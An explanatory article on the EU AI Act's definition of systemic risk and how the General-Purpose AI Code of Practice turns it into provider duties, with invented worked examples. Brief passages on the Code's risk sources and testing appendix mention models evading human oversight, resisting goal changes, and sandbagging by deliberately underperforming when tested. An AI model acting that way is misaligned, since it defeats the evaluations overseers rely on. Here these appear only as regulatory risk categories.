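# The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and how the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies it

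## What Article 3(65) says and which duties depend on it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have applied in stages since. Most of the Act governs AI systems, the finished products that a hospital or a bank might use. A separate chapter governs general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Every provider of such a model has duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks it creates, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

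Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long clause that sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. In July 2025 a group of experts completed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), whose Safety and Security Chapter turns that clause into a procedure that providers can follow. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, began enforcing their duties on 2 August 2026.

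### Where the term comes from

Bankers and financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to software. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, through the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, to the crisis of 2008. Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited definitions, describe it as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in single parts. For example, the risk is systemic if banks owe each other so much that one bank's failure causes others to fail. EU law adopted the idea after 2008. The 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

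The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, took the term "systemic risk" from finance but not its definition. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act requires them to examine four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and a group covering gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the list as open, so platforms may have to address systemic risks that are not on it.

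The AI Act defines systemic risk starting from what a model can do, while the older Digital Services Act lists systemic risks and starts from the size of the audience. Palumbo points out that a provider with few customers can therefore still generate systemic risk under the AI Act.

### The wording

In the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a systemic risk is a risk that meets these conditions:

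- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- it has "a significant impact on the Union market" on one of two grounds, with the words "due to" before each: the first is "their reach", the second "negative effects", whether these have already happened or a provider could reasonably foresee them, on any of five interests (fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety, and society as a whole);
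- and, at the end of the sentence, it or its effects (the grammar leaves this open) "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the value chain being the firms and users through which a model passes, from its developer to the people who use the products built on it.

Article 3(65) relies on two neighbouring definitions. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative to the best models of the day, so some model always meets it, however modest the whole field may be. Had the Act been in force in 2019, that year's best text generator would have met it.

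The wording of Article 3(65) has not changed since 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended many parts of the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. In Article 3, it rewrote point 14, on safety components, and added definitions of small and mid-sized firms, but left points 2, 63, 64 and 65 unchanged. It also left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, which contain the classification rules and the duties.

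### Risks specific to the most advanced models

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the word "specific" in Article 3(65), and the choice among them determines whether many of the harms that people associate with AI count as systemic risks.

Article 3(65) is unlikely to require that the *kind* of risk be unique to the most advanced models, because that reading would exclude nearly everything the legislature was worried about. Older models can already give some help with cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns and, according to Hacker and colleagues, with bioterrorism, so none of these kinds of risk would qualify.

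On a broader reading, the risk only has to arise from some ability that the most advanced models have, even if less advanced models have it too. Writing text and generating images would then count, so the definition would easily cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and large-scale discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would welcome that outcome as policy but reject it as a reading of the law, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which would be an odd way to test for an ability that every text generator has. They also cite the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which assume that these capabilities are particular to the most advanced models, and the Code, whose list of relevant capabilities includes ones such as cyber offence.

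On the remaining reading, the *level* of the risk has to be specific. A concrete risk meets this test if its estimated level is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. This reading is natural because Article 3(2) treats risk as a matter of degree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of someone using a model's help to release a pathogen is 1 in 100,000 with last year's models and 1 in 10,000 with this year's, and that the outbreak would be equally bad either way. If risk is probability times severity, it has grown tenfold. (The Act refers only to a "combination" of the two, which is vaguer, but Hacker and colleagues speak of a product.) That increase is specific to the new models, even though the danger existed before them. By contrast, if old and new models rank women below men equally often when sorting job applications, and do equal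 damage, the risk has not increased and is not systemic, however large it is.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails, citing as further support recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with the capabilities of models. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but impose no duties.) The level reading seems to fit the text best, but it has two awkward consequences.

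The Act does not fix the baseline for comparing a new model. A provider could compare it with last year's best model, the best model anyone can download for free, or its own previous release. These comparisons may give very different increases. A second problem is what Hacker and colleagues call the moving target problem. Since the most advanced models set the standard, a model can lose its high-impact capabilities because a competitor has released something better, even though its risks and users have not changed. If progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

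Hacker and colleagues argue that systemic risk should not be tied to the frontier at all. They point to image generators well behind the frontier that people have used to make sexualised pictures of others, and to ageing AI in banks that keeps failing. They propose defining systemic risk without reference to capability and limiting the duties separately, by compute, benchmark score, release date or company size. The Digital Omnibus made neither change.

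### Market impact, reach and harm

The Digital Services Act has no equivalent to the requirement of an impact on the Union market. Both laws are based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the Union power to legislate for the internal market, and the phrase may reflect that.

If "market" means trade and commerce, harm to dignity or democratic debate counts only to the extent that it affects economic life. Hacker and colleagues argue for a wider sense, because the Union market is a legal construction and fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it. On their view, large-scale harm to those rights is already harm to the market. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because a separate effect on the market still has to be shown. Palumbo reaches a similar conclusion based on the shared legal basis, reasoning that there may be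 no real difference between broad societal risks that affect the market indirectly and risks that concern it directly.

The dispute hardly matters for risks such as an epidemic or a long power cut, which would obviously affect the market by closing shops and factories. It matters for harms with little commercial effect, such as discrimination that seriously hurts each victim but moves no economic indicator.

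Because "or" joins the two grounds for market impact, a risk can meet that requirement through reach, without damage to any of the five interests, but it must still involve some harm. Grammatically, the clause would allow reach with no harm at all. "Their" is plural, so the reach is that of the capabilities or the models, and a model that half of Europe's companies use has a significant impact on the market whether or not anything goes wrong. But the definition requires a "risk" to have this impact, and a risk under Article 3(2) always involves harm.

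The "or" in Article 3(65) can be read as making reach a ground in its own right, or as joining two descriptions of the same harmful events. Suppose that thousands of firms run their invoicing on software built with one coding model, and a subtle flaw in the model stops invoices for a week without harming anyone's health or rights or threatening public security. On the first reading, this purely commercial loss can qualify if it also meets the other conditions. On the second, it qualifies only if it is bad enough to count as a negative effect on society as a whole. When Hacker and colleagues break the definition into its elements, they ask whether the risk is significant for rights, health, safety or society, and do not list reach as a separate ground. The text favours the first reading, since the drafters repeated "due to" before the second ground, as one does with alternatives.

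Palumbo doubts that the five interests work as the closed list they appear to be, because "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover almost any large harm. The definition also covers reasonably foreseeable effects that have not yet happened, so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before acting.

### What has to spread

The closing phrase, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", could describe either the "negative effects" just before it or the "risk" that opens the definition.

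If the effects have to propagate, then harm must travel from firm to firm. Some harms do, as when a company builds a biased model into recruitment software, three hundred employers buy it, and the bias reaches all of their applicants. But an epidemic spreads from person to person, regardless of which firms and users the model passed through. A provider could therefore argue that a pathogen designed with a model's help falls outside the definition, which would be a strange result. The requirement to propagate would also apply only to risks that qualify through their negative effects, and not to those that qualify through reach.

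If the risk has to propagate, the hazard spreads through the products that firms build on a model, because each product contains the model and its dangerous ability. Every chatbot built on a model that can help with weapons has the same ability, unless someone blocks it. Weapons risks fit this reading easily, as does the biased recruitment model. This is the better reading, and Hacker and colleagues adopt it, listing propagation as something to which the risk itself must be prone. However, they quote Article 3(65) with an "and" before "that can be propagated", which the European Commission's copy lacks. The "and" rules out any other reading, but the text is ambiguous without it. The Code's drafters also applied propagation to the risk, since they made it one of three essential characteristics of any systemic risk.

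Hacker and colleagues describe the spread of risk as vertical, from the model down into the services built on it, whereas content on a platform spreads horizontally among users. This description fits poorly with models that a developer still keeps to itself. The duties in Article 55 extend to risks that stem from a model's development, and an accident on the developer's own network, or a theft of the model's files, need not pass through any customer. But because the definition uses the word "can", the Act requires only a capacity to spread, which a model on its way to market has.

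Article 3(65) puts no figure on any of these conditions, including "significant" and "at scale", although Article 3 sets concrete thresholds for other terms. One death is enough for a "serious incident", and a "widespread infringement" requires harm to people in at least two other Member States, or three in some cases. The Digital Services Act also sets a numerical threshold, of 45 million users. The AI Act comes closest to giving a magnitude for systemic risk in recital 110, which includes the example of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. This indicates what the legislature had in mind, but an example in a recital sets no minimum, so a provider could not use it to show that harm to half a city is too small to qualify.

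### Which models the Act classifies

A provider does not have to resolve any of this to find out whether it has the heavier duties, because Article 51 uses a simpler test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of experts that advises it.

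Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A machine that performs a billion billion of them per second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and any other work meant to improve the model before deployment. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training on which developers now spend heavily, would seem to count, but the computation a finished model uses to answer questions would not.

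The threshold is an indirect measure of capability. Recital 111 describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The amount of computation creates a presumption about what the model can do, that presumption puts the model in a legal class, and the class carries a duty to look for harm. Nobody estimates harm before that last step. Two models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each both exceed the threshold, even if one developer removed every text on virology from the training data and the other removed nothing.

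Hacker and colleagues object that a compute threshold can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that society hardly uses. They also argue that better training methods have been weakening the link between compute and ability. Article 51(3) addresses the last point by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

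The fixed threshold is also in tension with the relative definition in Article 3(64). As training becomes more efficient, a new model can match the best in the field with less than 10^25 operations. It still has high-impact capabilities, but the presumption doesn't apply, so someone has to demonstrate them with benchmarks. An old model above the threshold is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities long after better models have overtaken it. In practice this softens the moving target problem, because the old model's provider has to act to end the presumption.

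A provider may contest a model's systemic-risk classification by showing, on the basis of the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk despite its compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Article 52(1), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for that classification or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A developer that has planned a training run above the threshold may therefore have to give notice before the run ends.

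Whether high-impact capabilities are enough on their own to classify a model as having systemic risk is open to argument. Article 51(1) provides that a model "shall be classified" if it meets "any" of the conditions, which suggests that they are. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also exhibit systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65), since otherwise a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards would be classified without posing that risk. The argument has some force as a matter of definitions, but if good safeguards could take a model out of the class, the provider would escape the duty to test whether they are good. The ground for contesting the classification is also the model's capabilities, which supports considering safeguards later, when the provider assesses and mitigates risk.

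Reach has its clearest role in designation by the Commission. The criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of computation used for training (or substitutes such as its cost or energy use) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 also lists autonomy, scalability, access to tools and the number of business and end users. The recital's test is broader than the one in the articles, since under it a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach.

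A three-year-old model that is far behind the frontier but runs inside thousands of products would count as posing systemic risk under the recital's test. It is hard to see how it would meet Article 3(65), which covers risks specific to capabilities that the model no longer shares with the best models. Under Article 51, the Commission could designate the model, but only if it found that the model's impact was equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities. The articles are binding but the recital is not, so reach is a factor for the Commission to weigh and does not automatically qualify a model. The role of reach was under discussion in 2025, when the Commission's Joint Research Centre published an external study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. The study carries the usual notice that it does not necessarily reflect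 the Commission's position.

### The duties in Article 55

Providers of models classified as having systemic risk have four duties beyond those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The first two below are based on Prighter's *Article 55*, a copy of the article, and the other two are based on the European Commission's summary.

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document it.
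- Assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
- Report serious incidents.
- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model.

Article 51 uses "systemic risk" to name a class of models, and Article 55 uses it to define which risks the providers of those models must assess and reduce. Each disputed word of Article 3(65) therefore affects what providers must do. One example is the model that ranks women below men no more often than its predecessors did. On the level reading of "specific", its provider must assess other risks in detail but has no duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess or reduce that bias. On the broadest reading, the provider does have that duty. The model is classified as having systemic risk on either reading.

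Under recital 118, if a model is part of a very large platform that complies with the risk rules of the Digital Services Act, the corresponding duties of the AI Act are presumed to be met, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this presumption works unless platforms examine how the model and the platform amplify each other's risks.

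Article 55 also obliges a provider to mitigate systemic risks without setting a level at which the remaining risk is acceptable. Palumbo sees no indication in either law that a provider must address every risk it has identified. He thinks the provider chooses which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. A provider that wants a firmer answer can follow the Code, which it may rely on to demonstrate compliance. However, recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation rules out the presumption of conformity that Hacker and colleagues attribute to the Code.

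## How the Code of Practice turns the definition into steps

A provider that follows the Code applies the definition in Article 3(65) in a fixed order of steps. It identifies the systemic risks that stem from its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are, it may proceed with the model. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

The steps are in the Safety and Security Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Chapter has ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures, and four appendices. Nine independent experts wrote it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament. According to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have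 the duties in the Chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

A Signatory begins by writing its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must contain the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and an estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company's management must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

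The Signatory must complete the full procedure at least once before that release. During development and afterwards, it also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as an amount of training computation, a stage of development or wider access to the model.

### The provider's own search for risks

Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory must search for systemic risks and also include four that the Code specifies, whatever its search finds.

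The Signatory starts the search by listing risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types to draw on, which match the interests in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples that the Signatory must draw on, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and to animals ("non-human welfare"), threats to economic security and to democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. The Signatory must also consider what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

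The Signatory then analyses the sources of each risk on the list. Appendix 1.3 gives 37 possible sources in three groups and allows for others. *Capabilities* are what the model can do, such as writing attack code, planning over long periods or evading human oversight. *Propensities* are what it tends to do, such as discriminating, inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. The third group covers *affordances* (the means a model has to act in a given setting) and other circumstances. This group includes the tools the model can use, the number of its users, how easily someone could strip out its safeguards, and how many people would want to misuse it.

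Article 51 classifies models mainly by their capabilities, but under the Code a risk can grow even when those capabilities stay the same. For example, if a company connects an existing model to the control software of a gas network, the model's access to a physical system is a new source of risk that the company has to take into account.

### Essential and contributing characteristics

To decide whether a risk is systemic, the Signatory considers its nature, which Appendix 1.2 describes through three essential characteristics and six contributing ones. The essential characteristics closely follow Article 3(65) but are worded more briefly.

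| Article 3(65) of the Act | Essential characteristic in Appendix 1.2.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models | The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | None |
| It has a significant impact on the Union market, due to reach or due to negative effects on five interests | The risk has a significant impact on the Union market | The two grounds are missing |
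| It, or its effects, can propagate at scale across the value chain | "Said impact" can propagate at scale across the value chain | The impact is what must spread |

The Code turns the definition's five interests into the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 and treats reach as a contributing characteristic. The purely commercial loss from a faulty invoicing model could arguably count as a systemic risk under Article 3(65) because of the model's reach. Under the Code, the loss must fit one of the five types before it goes on the provider's list. It probably does, since economic security is among the examples, but reach alone would not be enough.

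Propagation appears in a list about the nature of the risk, but the words "said impact" mean that the impact on the market has to spread. This reopens the objection that an epidemic does not spread from firm to firm. The Code addresses the objection by requiring signatories, in cases of doubt, to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. Its glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. For epidemics the dispute has no practical effect anyway, because biological attacks and accidents are on the fixed list.

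The six contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2.2 are:

- *capability-dependent*: the risk grows with the capabilities of models, or may emerge only at the frontier;
- *reach-dependent*: it grows with the model's reach;
- *high velocity*: it can materialise quickly, possibly faster than anyone can mitigate it;
- *compounding or cascading*: it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
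- *difficult or impossible to reverse*: the harm is permanent, or repairing it would take extraordinary effort, money or time;
- *asymmetric impact*: a few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

The idea that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach comes from recital 110 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* reproduces. However, on the level reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues favour, every risk that passes the essential test already depends on capabilities. Listing capability-dependence as a contributing characteristic therefore adds little, except perhaps as a measure of how steeply the risk rises.

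The two lists make scale essential, so a risk whose impact cannot spread at scale is not systemic. Speed and irreversibility only contribute. For example, if a hospital's engineers connect a model to a machine that no other hospital owns, and an error kills a patient within seconds, the harm is fast and irreversible. The risk is still not systemic, because the harm cannot spread beyond that hospital. By contrast, an advanced model might be so persuasive about home remedies that, over five years, millions of people in many countries stop going to the doctor. This change would be slow, and a good public campaign could reverse it, but the risk could still be systemic, provided that less advanced models could not have had the same effect.

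Appendix 1.2.2 does not weight the contributing characteristics or specify how many of them a risk must have. Two Signatories could therefore both follow the appendix while one treats irreversibility as nearly decisive and the other gives it almost no importance.

The characteristics also have a role at only one stage. They "inform systemic risk identification" (Appendix 1.2), so they help to decide whether a risk is systemic. Whether a systemic risk is acceptable is a separate decision under Measure 4.1, which doesn't mention speed or irreversibility. The Signatory must take into account what it learned during identification, so it may well be stricter about permanent harm, but the Code doesn't require this.

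### The four specified risks

Every Signatory must also assess the four risks in Appendix 1.4:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks*: enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- *Loss of control*: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
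- *Harmful manipulation*: enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or decision-makers in high-stakes positions.

The list draws on the other parts of Appendix 1 and on international approaches to AI risk. A provider cannot leave out a listed risk by arguing that it lacks an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The provider may conclude that its model adds very little to the danger only after analysing the risk, and it must still define risk levels for it. Other harms are covered only if the provider's own search identifies them as systemic risks.

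The descriptions of CBRN risks and cyber offence include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage they could do. Both are comparisons with a baseline that the Code, like Article 3(65), does not fix. But the provider has to look at the specified risks whatever the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects only how large each risk appears to be.

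### From a scenario to an estimate

Suppose that a company has trained a new model and has reached cyber offence on its list. (The company and all the figures that follow are invented.)

Measure 2.2 requires systemic risk scenarios, which describe how a risk might become real. In one of the company's scenarios, a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many European payment companies run, builds an attack around it, and stops card payments in several countries for days. The Code requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, by methods at least as good as best practice.

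The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model (Measure 3.1). It could look up how often criminals have attacked payment companies, check what competing models can do, and interview bank security staff.

Next, the company tests the model (Measure 3.2). Signatories may use question sets, benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The tests must be at least state of the art and must include some open-ended exploration to find abilities nobody thought to look for. In the example, the company gives the model 100 copies of software with known flaws and counts how many the model can break into.

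Weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe, and much of Appendix 3 is about preventing this. Testers have to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. If the criminal group could give the model better tools, let it try each problem a hundred times or retrain it to stop refusing, the testers must be able to do the same. They must minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. If the company's decision depends on its safeguards, it must test how well they withstand attack.

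Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) connects the test results to the probability of an attack by tracing the steps from the model's abilities to the harm. The test results alone do not give that probability, because a model that could break into payment software causes no harm if nobody uses it for that. The company might split its scenario into two steps, estimating a 2 to 10% chance each year that some group makes a serious attempt with the model's help, and a 5 to 10% chance that such an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.1% a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 1%.

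Under Measure 3.4, the company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate need not contain any numbers. The company could express its cyber risk in any of the three forms that the Measure gives as examples:

- "moderate", a qualitative score;
- "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high", a qualitative matrix;
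- 0.1–1% × EUR 1–10 billion of damage, a quantitative matrix that follows the Code's template "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage".

The template doesn't include a period, but the figures mean little without one. The company uses a year.

Only the third form allows a calculation. At the low end, a 0.1% chance of EUR 1 billion of damage is an expected loss of EUR 1 million a year. At the high end, a 1% chance of EUR 10 billion is an expected loss of EUR 100 million a year. The high estimate is 100 times the low one because the probability and the damage are each uncertain by a factor of ten.

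Two risks with the same expected loss can also differ in severity. A 1% chance of losing EUR 1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing EUR 10 billion both come to EUR 10 million a year, but the economy would recover much more easily from the smaller loss. The template is in euros, and the Code gives no method for converting deaths or lost elections into money. Providers may use another unit, because the Code allows "other adequate formats".

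Measure 3.5 requires the company to keep monitoring the model after release for information that could change its assessment, for example through user feedback, bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) and searches for known malware. If criminals use the model far more often than the company assumed, its 2 to 10% estimate was wrong and it has to reconsider the assessment.

### Tiers and the safety margin

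A company that signs the Code must decide in advance how it will judge its results. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable systemic risk tiers for each risk it has identified. The tiers must refer to what the model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk that the company found in its own search, it may use other criteria, but the four specified risks always need tiers.

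While the Code was still in draft, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) wrote that risk tiers make people decide how much risk they will accept and set a definite point at which stronger precautions begin. It suggested that tiers could classify AI systems by the harm they are expected to cause. The Code instead requires tiers to be defined by capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. Capabilities are easier to test, but they are only part of the risk. Two models could score the same on every test and belong to the same capability tier, but one with a hundred million anonymous users would be much more likely to help a criminal than one with a thousand vetted users.

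In the example, the company sets its next cyber tier at 50 of the 100 test tasks. Its new model solves 42, so it appears to be below the tier. But the Code also requires a safety margin, which must account for the possibilities that the model may improve after the test, that the test may have missed some of its abilities, and that safeguards may fail. The company's earlier models gained up to 10 tasks after release, as users found better tools and prompts for them. With a margin of 10, the company has to act once a model solves 40 tasks, so it has to act on this one. With a margin of 5, it would not have to act until a model solved 45. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code doesn't set its size.

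A model that reaches a high tier can still be acceptable for release if its safeguards are strong enough. The Framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards needed at each tier. Companies draw the lines between tiers very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares their published policies, so readers can check them against Measure 4.1.

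METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template Framework that draws mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). It provides example language under headings such as risk acceptance and estimated timelines to higher tiers, with placeholders where each company fills in its own values.

### Whether the example risk is acceptable

The Code does not specify whether an expected loss of EUR 1 to 100 million a year is acceptable. Its glossary does not define "acceptable", and it defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" only as the criteria that Signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires Signatories to justify how their criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, but it contains no standard for judging the justification.

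Two companies with identical estimates could therefore reach opposite decisions. Suppose company A accepts any cyber risk with an expected loss below EUR 200 million a year. Its whole range is well below that ceiling, so it releases the model. Company B does not accept more than a 0.5% yearly chance of an event that costs EUR 1 billion or more. The top of its range is 1%, so it cannot proceed. Because cyber offence is a specified risk, each company would also have to define capability tiers, but it could attach its ceiling to them. Both rules are measurable, and each company could plausibly defend its own.

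The "overall systemic risk" is harder still to judge. If the other three specified risks had the same range as the cyber risk, the expected losses from all four would add up to EUR 4 to 400 million a year. If the company scored one of them only as "moderate", it would have no figure to add for that risk. The Code requires a judgement on the overall risk but does not require a method for combining the individual risks.

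Company B now has to follow Measure 4.2. A Signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and this includes a model it never releases. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision.

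Suppose company B offers the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and estimates that this lowers the yearly chance of a serious attempt from 2–10% to 1–4%. The chance of a successful attack falls to between 0.05% and 0.4%, below the company's ceiling of 0.5%. Company B still needs a safety margin, because thieves could take over a checked customer's account. If it can justify why the gap between 0.4% and 0.5% is wide enough, it may release the model.

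### The Model Report

Commitment 7 requires the company to explain all of this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). The most important part of the report is the reasons for proceeding, which Measure 7.2 covers. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and the justification must include its safety margins. The company must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

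Company B might write that its reasoning fails if more than a certain number of checked accounts turn out to belong to criminals. The requirement is useful because the company commits in advance to what would count as evidence against its decision. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report.

The report must also contain the estimates, the results of the risk modelling, all relevant test results and how the testers obtained them. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can judge the results itself instead of relying on a score. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards.

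Other grounds for updating the report are serious incidents, new tools for the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. The company must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The company must report serious incidents separately, by deadlines that depend on the harm.

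The company must give the AI Office access to the full report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so the AI Office will often read the justification after people have started using the model.

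### Who decides how much risk is too much

The main criticism of this arrangement is that providers largely define the risk they are answerable for. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticizes the Act itself on this ground. He argues that legislators used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty about what these models might do, and left private companies to make key decisions about what it covers. He draws on sociologists who regard risk as partly a product of the institutions that describe it. On that view, a company that decides which risks are systemic also helps to decide what the risks are. He adds that the concept makes it look as if regulators have acted, while leaving unresolved whether the risks exist and how far they extend.

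Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and partly redundant, and asks in the paper's full title whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), who reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions for *Global AI Governance Overview*, similarly find that the rules on risk assessment have detailed structures but too little guidance on how to carry them out.

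These critics have some support in the Code. A provider that wanted to do as little as possible could formally complete every step by rejecting every harm outside the fixed list as not "specific" to advanced models, writing two thin scenarios for each remaining risk, scoring the results "moderate", placing the next tier well above its model, and choosing a small safety margin. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers determine the acceptable level of risk themselves. Commercial interests could influence that choice.

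But a provider who did this would probably be breaking the Code, because most of the steps have quality requirements. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods for tests, risk modelling and estimates. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, welcomes the Code for turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards. That is fair for methods, but no state of the art exists for deciding how much money or how many lives a society should be willing to lose.

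Companies must also put their choices in writing before they make a decision. CSET considers this critical because a company with pre-defined tiers cannot loosen its tolerance just before a release. This was a real change, since CSET described acceptable risk thresholds in July 2025 as almost universally undefined among the leading companies. However, the protection is weaker than CSET suggests, because Measure 1.3 allows a company to update its Framework "as appropriate" and does not forbid raising a tier. The company must still record how and why it changed the Framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

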